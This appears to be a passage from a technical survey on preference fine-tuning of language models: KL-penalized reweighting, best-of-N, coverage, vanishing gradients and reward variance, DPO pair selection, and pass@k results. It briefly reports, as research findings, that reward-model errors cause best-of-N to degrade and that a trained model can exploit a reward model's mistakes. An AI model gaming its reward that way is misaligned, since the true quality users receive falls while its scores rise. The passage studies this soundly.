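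For normal rewards, $\sigma$ equals the reward spread $s$. For other distributions it can be larger, so the spread alone doesn't give a strict limit. The running example at $\beta = 1$ has a spread of 0.88 and moves 1.19 nats. Using the spread as $\sigma$ in the formula gives a maximum gain of 1.36, but the actual gain is 1.90, because the rare answer with reward 6 increases the gain possible from selection more than it increases the standard deviation.

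### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others as they are before renormalization. If $p$ is the starting success rate and $p'$ the new one, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

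The log-odds of success therefore rise by the same amount on every problem, but the gain in percentage points varies enormously. With $1/\beta = 2$, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4 |

A model may gain little from preference fine-tuning because it already succeeds almost every time, or because it almost never does. A test where the model starts with a success rate of 95% or 0.01% therefore provides little evidence about the tuning method.

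The reward spread is largest at a success rate of 50%, but the largest gain in the table is at 27%. With a very strong penalty, the gain would be largest at 50%. As the penalty weakens, the largest gain shifts towards problems that start below 50%, which have more room to improve.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N also reweights the starting model's answers, but by rank. Let $Q$ be the share of those answers that are no better than a given answer $y$. According to Gui and colleagues, if ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies the starting probability of $y$ by $N Q^{N-1}$. At N = 16, this factor is 16 for the best answer, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 for a median answer.

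This leads to two simple formulas. The first is for the win rate, the chance that best-of-N's answer beats a single fresh answer from the starting model. There are N + 1 independent answers in all, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(N+1)$ and best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. The second formula is for the KL divergence. The logarithm of the reweighting factor is $\log N + (N-1)\log Q$, and the average of $\log Q$ over the answers that best-of-N returns is $-1/N$, so

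$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With ties, this value becomes an upper limit. If every answer has the same reward and best-of-N breaks ties at random, the distribution doesn't change, so the true divergence is zero. Mroueh proves that the formula remains an upper limit under broad conditions and notes that many earlier papers treated it as exact.

The gain in reward depends on the whole distribution. For normal rewards, it is the spread $s$ times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

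| N | Expected gain | KL (nats) | Largest possible gain at that KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 s | 0.64 | 1.13 s | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 s | 1.84 | 1.92 s | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 3.62 | 2.69 s | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s | 5.91 | 3.44 s | 99.9% |

The fourth column is $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain from exponential reweighting at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gain from best-of-N is within 10% of this in every row. Best-of-N comes even closer to the best possible result when the goal is to maximize the win rate. Gui and colleagues derived the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence, and best-of-N falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at N = 2.

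The number of samples needed rises much faster than the gain in quality. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises expected quality by 0.74 s, where s is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by 0.73 s. The win rate doesn't depend on s, so it can approach 100% even when the candidates barely differ in quality.

These are best-of-N's gains in the running example, where the rewards are far from normal, with the best answer at its original 1% and at 0.01%:

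| N | Gain, best answer at 1% | Gain, best answer at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 1.33 |

With four samples, the two starting models look nearly the same, because neither is likely to produce its best answer. With a hundred samples, the first model produces its best answer 63% of the time and the second 1%. An evaluation that uses few samples could easily miss this difference.

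Training can teach a model to produce answers like those selection would pick, so that it needs only one sample per prompt. Gui and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt in a public dialogue dataset and trained models to imitate best-of-8. Supervised training on the best answers improved the models only marginally. A combined objective that also used the worst answer in each group achieved much higher win rates, with little change in answer length. The worst answers evidently contain useful information that is lost when a model only imitates the best ones.

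### Three definitions of coverage

The examples so far have one best answer with a known probability. Theorists have generalized this probability in several ways, usually by comparing the starting model with a target model that gives good answers. On their measures of coverage, a lower value means better coverage.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define a coverage coefficient for each prompt as the average ratio of the target's probability to the starting model's, taken over the target's answers:

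$$C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{target}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

They also use a stricter version, $C_\infty(x)$, which takes the largest ratio instead of the average.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile. It is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the starting model:

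$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{target}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define response coverage without using a target model. It is the average over prompts of $1/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives an answer with the highest possible reward. For a single prompt, $1/p(x)$ is the expected number of samples until an optimal answer appears.

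The following table applies the definitions to the running example, first for a target that always gives the best answer and then for the reweighted model at $\beta = 1$:

| | Always the best answer | Reweighted with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio $C$ | 100 | 13.2 |
| Largest ratio $C_\infty$ | 100 | 35.3 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | 1 | 0.35 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{50}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Response coverage | 100 | 100 |

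Response coverage is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on a target. The other measures improve when the target is less ambitious.

The definitions also weight hard prompts differently. Suppose a model gives an optimal answer half the time on 99% of prompts and once in a million tries on the remaining 1%. Its response coverage is about 10,000, almost entirely because of the hard prompts. Yet best-of-16 succeeds on nearly all the others. For a target that always gives one optimal answer, $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is 0.01, the share of hard prompts. The coverage profile is therefore a better guide to the average score with a realistic number of samples.

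### Why best-of-N needs coverage

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to perform well. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half. If N is at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, then best-of-N's mean reward is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the target's. Best-of-N can therefore match the target, up to $\varepsilon$, except on answers that the starting model produces at least M times less often than the target does.

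They also prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N to come close to the target under every reward function. For any starting model, target and N of at least 2, some reward function makes the expected reward of best-of-N fall short of the target's by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The proof uses a reward of 1 for answers at least 2N times as likely under the target as under the starting model, and 0 for all others. The chance that at least one of N samples from the starting model earns the reward is at most N times the chance that a single sample does, and so at most half the target's chance of earning it.

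Because the theorem refers only to "some reward function", it rules out a general guarantee without coverage but doesn't show that every poorly covered target leads to poor results. A starting model may cover one target poorly and still do well on a real task, because it reaches equally good answers that the target never gives. For example, a mathematician who always proves a theorem by induction would be a poorly covered target for a model that usually writes direct proofs, yet both could score 1.

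If the only correct answer to a problem has a probability of 1/1000, the chance of missing it N times in a row is $0.999^N$. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 samples. The sufficiency theorem gives about 6,000 in this case, only twice the number needed. Making the model give the answer every time would require a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

Under the KL-penalized objective, an answer that has probability p under the base model becomes about as likely as all the others combined when its reward exceeds theirs by roughly $\beta \log(1/p)$. This is $6.9\beta$ for p = 1/1000 and $13.8\beta$ for one in a million. The expected number of samples needed to find the answer grows in proportion to $1/p$, but the KL penalty for making it likely grows only with $\log(1/p)$. An exact optimizer could therefore make an answer likely even if it is too rare to find by sampling in practice.

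### When the reward model makes mistakes

The analysis so far has assumed a perfect reward. With an imperfect one, coverage limits the result even if computation is free. Huang, Block and colleagues measure a reward model's error as the root mean square difference between its scores and the true rewards, averaged over the starting model's answers. They show that for any method of selecting answers, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the target's by at least

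$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\cdot\text{error},$$

where C is the coverage coefficient and is at least 16. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 when C is 16 but 0.10 when C is 1,600.

A reward model's average error depends very little on its scores for rare answers. If an answer has a probability of 1/1000, the model can misjudge it by 0.3 and still have a root mean square error below 0.01, provided its other scores are right. A method that moves a lot of probability to rare answers therefore relies on the scores whose accuracy affects the average error least.

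Best-of-N is particularly vulnerable to this. Huang, Block and colleagues bound its shortfall by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards no greater than 1, the sum is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\cdot\text{error}.$$

The first term shrinks with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them, while the second grows because a bad answer with an inflated score is also more likely to be there. With an error of 0.01 and a C of 10, the sum is smallest at about 160 samples, where it equals 0.19. If C is 100, the minimum moves to about 740 samples and rises to 0.41. With worse coverage, the method needs more samples, which makes it more vulnerable to the reward model's mistakes.

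Huang, Block and colleagues observed this reversal in experiments on GSM8K with several starting models. As N increased, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative algorithm weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. The weights rise linearly rather than exponentially with the score, so a single inflated score can't dominate. They prove that this algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples.

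The KL formulas describe the reward that a method optimizes. Mroueh also concludes that the true gain is smaller than the gain in this reward when the reward model overestimates the answers that tuning favours.

### Does a language model rule anything out?

A natural objection is that the starting model sets no limit, because it gives some probability to every possible string, including the best answer to every prompt. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer a non-zero probability, so does the solution of the KL-penalized objective. On this view, a small enough $\beta$ will make any answer the most probable one.

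A solution can be possible for the starting model to produce but too unlikely to find by sampling. Suppose a solution requires 30 decisions and the starting model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time, so the whole solution has a probability of $10^{-30}$. Training the model to produce that solution every time requires a KL divergence of about 69 nats from the starting model, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 6.9 units of reward. That penalty might be acceptable if the solution were already known, but finding it with best-of-N would take around $10^{30}$ samples, which is impossible in practice.

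Training that adjusts the model in steps could in principle do better than sampling from a fixed model, because early improvements can make later ones easier to find, but it can also do worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, which raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. They constructed a one-prompt problem in which the starting model's response coverage is at most 6, so best-of-N would find an optimal answer in a handful of samples. Under REINFORCE, the probability of the optimal answer first falls to an exponentially small value, even though the mean reward rises throughout. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

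The running example suggests how this can happen. In a simple model with a separate parameter for each answer, REINFORCE changes each parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. At the start, this product is 0.19 × 1.27 = 0.24 for the answer with reward 3, but only 0.01 × 4.27 = 0.04 for the best answer, which has reward 6. An answer's log-probability changes by the change in its own parameter minus the probability-weighted average of all the changes, which is −0.11 here. The log-probability of the answer with reward 3 therefore rises more than twice as fast as that of the best answer (0.35 against 0.15), so the best answer becomes less likely relative to it. The exact solution instead makes the best answer more likely relative to the answer with reward 3, by a factor of $e^{3/\beta}$.

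Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the starting model. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also stop the model from improving much. To avoid both problems, they periodically reset the reference to the current model and apply a strong penalty around each new reference. If every stage found its exact solution, the probabilities after t stages would be proportional to the starting ones multiplied by $e^{t r/\beta}$. The remaining shortfall would be at most $\beta \log C / t$, where C is the response coverage, so worsening C from 100 to 10,000 would only double the number of stages needed for the same bound.

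But each stage has to estimate its solution from samples. For a simplified version of PPO with resets, applied to models that learn only a weighting of fixed features, the researchers' bound on the total number of samples grows roughly in proportion to C itself. The guarantee therefore requires about 100 times as many samples when C goes from 100 to 10,000.

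## Why similar candidates give a weak training signal

The limits derived so far assume that training finds the best way to reweight a model's answers. In practice, an algorithm uses only a few sampled answers per prompt and learns which to favour from the differences between their rewards. When those differences are small, learning can be very slow even if the model could still improve a lot.

### How the policy gradient vanishes

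REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all follow estimates of the policy gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the mean reward fastest. For one prompt it is

$$\nabla \bar r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Each sampled answer pulls the parameters towards making that answer more likely, with a strength proportional to its reward. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if every answer had the same weight, the pulls would cancel on average. Subtracting the mean reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

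$$\nabla \bar r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

If all candidates have the same reward, every term is zero. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla \bar r\| \;\le\; s(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2},$$

where $s(x)$ is the reward spread under the current model. The square root depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters, and rewards don't enter into it. Halving the spread therefore halves the largest possible gradient. The mean reward doesn't appear in the bound either, so a model whose answers are all equally bad gets no more signal than one whose answers are all excellent.

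This is why a GRPO group with equal rewards teaches the model nothing. If eight birthday poems all score 0.7, all eight differences from the mean are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

If one poem scores 0.71 instead, GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by a very small standard deviation. The better poem gets a value of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, the same values as if the better poem had scored 1.7. The division restores the size of the update but can't make it more reliable. If the reward model's scores vary by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to quality, GRPO learns from that noise as strongly as from a real difference.

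With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of answers gives no training signal when all are right or all are wrong. For eight answers, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The chance is 0.8% when $p$ is 50%, 43% when it is 90%, and 92% when it is 99% or 1%.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues identified this obstacle in language model training in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). They proved that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $s^{2/3}$. This bound is looser than the one above when the spread $s$ is small, but it also goes to zero as $s$ does. PPO's gradient equals the policy gradient at the start of each iteration, so it vanishes there too. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little spread still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

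The problem also occurs in practice. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for text generation, there were many prompts for which the pretrained model's outputs all received almost the same low reward. Reinforcement learning did little for these prompts, and it did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on the datasets where they were more common. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and rewarding entropy did not adequately fix the problem. A short stage of supervised training first worked better because it left fewer prompts with almost no variation in reward. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

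### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. In 2025, Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when the reward variance is low. They proved that the time needed to raise the mean reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

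$$c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s(x)^2\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and the spreads are those of the starting model. An eighth of the variance doubles this minimum time, and a thousandth multiplies it by ten. The same bound applies whether the improvement is in the reward used for training or in the true quality of the answers.

The constant $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If that sensitivity grew greatly during training, the bound would weaken. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates its gradients from samples.

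A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, so a perfectly accurate one might score four answers 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Best-of-N would still pick the best answer because it uses only the ranking, but the policy gradient would be tiny.

The variance also depends on which answers the language model gives. Suppose A and B are excellent answers to the same prompt. One reward model gives 1 to A and 0 to everything else, while another gives 1 only to B. If a language model gives A 20% of the time and B 0.01% of the time, the first reward model has a variance of 0.16 and the second 0.0001. If these probabilities were reversed, the second reward model would be better for training. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that the better reward model can depend on the starting model, even among starting models with the same mean true reward. The proof covers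 only a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer.

### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after a supervised stage. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the average of the others. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the starting model's own answers and existing pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also compressed the true reward so that its ranking stayed perfect but its scores moved closer together, and they put all the rewards on a common scale. These are five of the seven rewards they compared:

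| Reward used for training | Variance over the starting model's answers | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on the starting model's answers correlated at −0.76 and −0.28, respectively. These correlations are negative partly because the comparison includes the compressed reward, which is perfectly accurate but trains the model slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the rise in true reward, at 0.94. These results come from only a handful of reward models.

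Another experiment paired several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion. Which reward model produced the highest true reward depended on the starting model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

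These results support the claim that the training signal comes from differences in reward. They are less direct evidence about output diversity, because the main experiment changes the reward model and keeps the starting model fixed. The theorem covers both cases, but a direct test would vary the spread of the starting model's answers while keeping their average quality the same.

### What DPO learns from a near tie

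DPO behaves differently when two answers are almost equally good. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the difference $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for $y_w$ minus the same quantity for $y_l$. At the start of training, the tuned model equals the starting model, so $h$ is zero and $\sigma(-h)$ is one half for every pair. DPO only receives the label, so it gives a near tie the same weight as a clear win.

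When two answers have nearly equal rewards, the preference label is close to random. If the rewards differ by 0.1, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Over many judgements, most of the updates cancel, and the average update is proportional to $\sigma(0.1) - 0.5$, or 0.025. For a reward difference of 3, this factor is 0.45, about 18 times as large. A reward model that always picks the answer it scores higher avoids the cancellation, but it may consistently pick the wrong answer when the difference is smaller than its own error.

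Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. If an answer is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the DPO objective does not favor changing that answer's probability relative to similar answers. If this is true of every answer, the DPO optimum is the starting model.

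### Which answers to pair

Sampling more candidates should make clear differences easier to find. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned on conversations and one instruction-tuned by the model's developer. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and used DPO to train the models on pairs of the best and worst answers.

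Drawing more samples per prompt did not reliably raise the win rate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, and 43.0% with 60. A run with 400 samples reached 42.0%.

Xiao and colleagues then kept 200 samples per prompt and changed which ones they paired. For each prompt, they selected the best answer, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one or two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven answers make 21 possible pairings, and the researchers trained a separate model on each. Some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

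| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 23.8% |
| Best of 200 | Worst of 200 | 43.1% |
| Best of 200 | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 48.1% |
| 2 above the mean | 2 below the mean | 48.2% |
| Best of 200 | The mean | 47.7% |
| Best of 200 | 2 above the mean | 25.9% |
| 2 below the mean | Worst of 200 | 25.4% |

Training on pairs of similar quality improved the model very little, even when both answers were excellent. Pairing the best answer with the worst of 200 also helped less than pairing it with an ordinary bad answer, although the best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to outliers. The worst of 200 answers probably has obvious defects that a model can learn to avoid without getting much better at anything else.

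Their solution is to reject the worst of five random answers and prefer the best of all the samples. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. In some cases the gains shrank as the number of samples grew, as expected from best-of-N theory. If rewards are normally distributed, going from the best of 5 to the best of 200 raises the expected reward of the preferred answer by only 1.6 standard deviations.

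Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers of different quality. When they always rejected the worst answer and raised the quality of the preferred one from low to best, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always preferred the best answer and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. The starting model scored 12.7%.

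Another comparison separated the quality of the preferred answer from the gap between the two answers. Better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points when the gap was about the same. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were identical.

The smallest average gap that Pan and colleagues tested was 1.34 on their reward model's scale. If that scale follows the Bradley-Terry model, judges would pick the better answer 79% of the time, so these pairs were far from ties. That may explain why their result seems to conflict with the results for near ties, where the best of 200 answers was useless as the preferred answer when the rejected one was almost as good. Both studies suggest that the gap has to be large enough to give a reliable label, and that beyond this point improving the preferred answer helps more than worsening the rejected one.

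The two studies also drew their answers from different sources. Xiao and colleagues sampled all their answers from the starting model, so the quality of the preferred ones depended on that model's reward spread. Pan and colleagues used answers from many models. Some of those answers may have been better than anything the starting model was likely to write, so part of the gain could come from imitation. When the preferred answers stayed fixed and the rejected ones came from the model being trained, DPO reached 37.6%, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers reached 35.8%. A developer can therefore get past a narrow range of candidates by adding good answers from elsewhere, but the improvement then no longer comes mainly from selecting among the model's own answers.

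### Offline pairs and on-policy samples

Standard DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs. PPO is on-policy because it keeps sampling and scoring answers from the model it is training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves that offline methods need data with broader coverage of possible answers than online methods do to guarantee a good result.

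Coverage here is the largest ratio between a tuned model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, when the pairs come from the starting model. DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every model that training could return, while PPO needs a bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. In both cases, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most proportional to the bound times the square root of the mean squared error in the learned reward.

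The methods differ because PPO computes the KL penalty on fresh samples, so it penalizes the model for drifting towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. DPO only compares probabilities for answers in its dataset. Suppose the data cover two answers, and the rewards DPO learns for them are both 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, each answer ends up with $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% can go to a third answer that the data don't cover, however bad it is.

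A real language model gives every answer some probability, so DPO's ratio is never infinite, but it can be so large that the guarantee is worthless. PPO's guarantee can also be weak: if the reward model's scores stay between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the theorem only limits the KL divergence to 20 nats, which still allows very large ratios for individual answers.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid that combines DPO with a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples. On a summarization task with Pythia-2.8B, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The improvement fits their explanation, though PPO still had higher win rates on this task.

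Offline training can sometimes make good answers more likely even if they are missing from the data, because answers share the network's parameters. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in its pairs, but this can't hold exactly once parameters are shared. In an example from Song and colleagues, three answers start out equally likely, and the model represents the second as halfway between the first and the third. If the data contain only a preference for the second over the third, training also favours the first. One such update could change the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, which doubles the probability of the unjudged first answer and makes the preferred second answer less likely. DPO would make the same update whether the first answer was the best or the worst.

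On-policy training can test such a guess by sampling the answer and scoring it. It also improves coverage as it goes, because each round draws from a better model. In the running example, with the best answer at 0.01%, repeating the exact reweighting at $\beta = 1$ from each new model gives:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the best answer | Chance that a pair of samples contains it |
|---|---|---|
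| 0 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% |
| 3 | 79% | 96% |

A dataset sampled once from the starting model would stay at 0.02%. The staged method that Huang, Jiang and colleagues analysed in 2026 works this way. But the table assumes exact solutions, and the first round is the hardest because it requires finding an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples. On-policy training with sampled gradients can also reduce coverage if it settles on a mediocre answer too early.

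### Raters' preference for typical answers

The judgements themselves can favour common answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues report that human raters tend to prefer answers that a base model already finds likely. A simple way to represent this is to add a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical ones. This treats the starting model's probabilities as a stand-in for the base model's. Putting the reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

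$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common even when quality is equal. Suppose two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 and the first answer rises to 69%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent is 11 and the first answer rises to 99%.

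Such a preference makes rewards differ between answers of equal quality, so a wide spread of rewards doesn't always provide a useful training signal. It also lowers the reward of excellent answers that are rare. With the same $\alpha$, an answer that is a thousand times less likely than another loses 0.69 units of reward relative to it, so raters favour the rarer answer only if its quality is more than 0.69 units higher.

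### Slow learning and true limits

A weak signal may only delay an improvement. Suppose a model has one right answer and one wrong answer to a prompt, each with its own parameter, and training follows exact gradients with no KL penalty. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, and $p$ grows at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2$, or twice the variance squared. The time needed to reach a success rate of 50% is then:

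| Starting success rate | Reward spread | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 54 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 5,000 |

All three runs would eventually approach 100%, so the low spread does not impose a ceiling. But stopping at time 60 would give a large gain in the first two and almost none in the third. The 2025 theorem's minimum time is conservative in this example. Between the last two rows, it grows by a factor of 4.6, while the actual time grows by a factor of 93.

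If all the candidates are equally good, choosing among them gains nothing, even with longer training or a better reward model. The problem is less serious when the candidates differ in quality but the reward model gives them similar scores. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the exact solution as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so a developer can recover the original solution by lowering $\beta$, although the gradients remain small. Scaling the rewards back up also scales up the noise in the gradient estimates, and in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues it did not change the pattern of results.

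In their main experiment, the results depended heavily on when training stopped. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and could reverse as the language model exploited the reward models' mistakes.

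In the 2023 experiments, a short supervised stage was enough to make reinforcement learning work, which suggests that vanishing gradients had kept the model from improving on many prompts. But the supervised examples also showed the model good answers that it had rarely or never given, so they may have changed which answers it could learn to give as well as how fast it learned.

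## Whether training can reach answers the starting model almost never gives

According to Premise 1, fine-tuning mostly shifts probability among answers the starting model already gives. A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer, so a test of this premise needs a practical cutoff, such as whether a correct answer turns up in a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Most tests use verifiable-reward training.

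### Base models catch up when both models get many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the share of problems that models solved within k attempts before and after verifiable-reward training. For mathematics, they used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and versions of them that other researchers had trained with GRPO. That training skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the base model was also the starting model. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME competition.

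The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two models from stronger training recipes led their base models by nearly 30% with one attempt but still fell behind as k grew. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although those runs started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

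Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 olympiad-style problems for training and 821 for testing:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

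Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The base model did not score highest in every comparison at large k. Models trained with three of the six algorithms tested in this setup matched or slightly exceeded its pass@256 on the new problems. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, against 96.2% for the base model.

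On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same per-token probability as the more typical of its own solutions.

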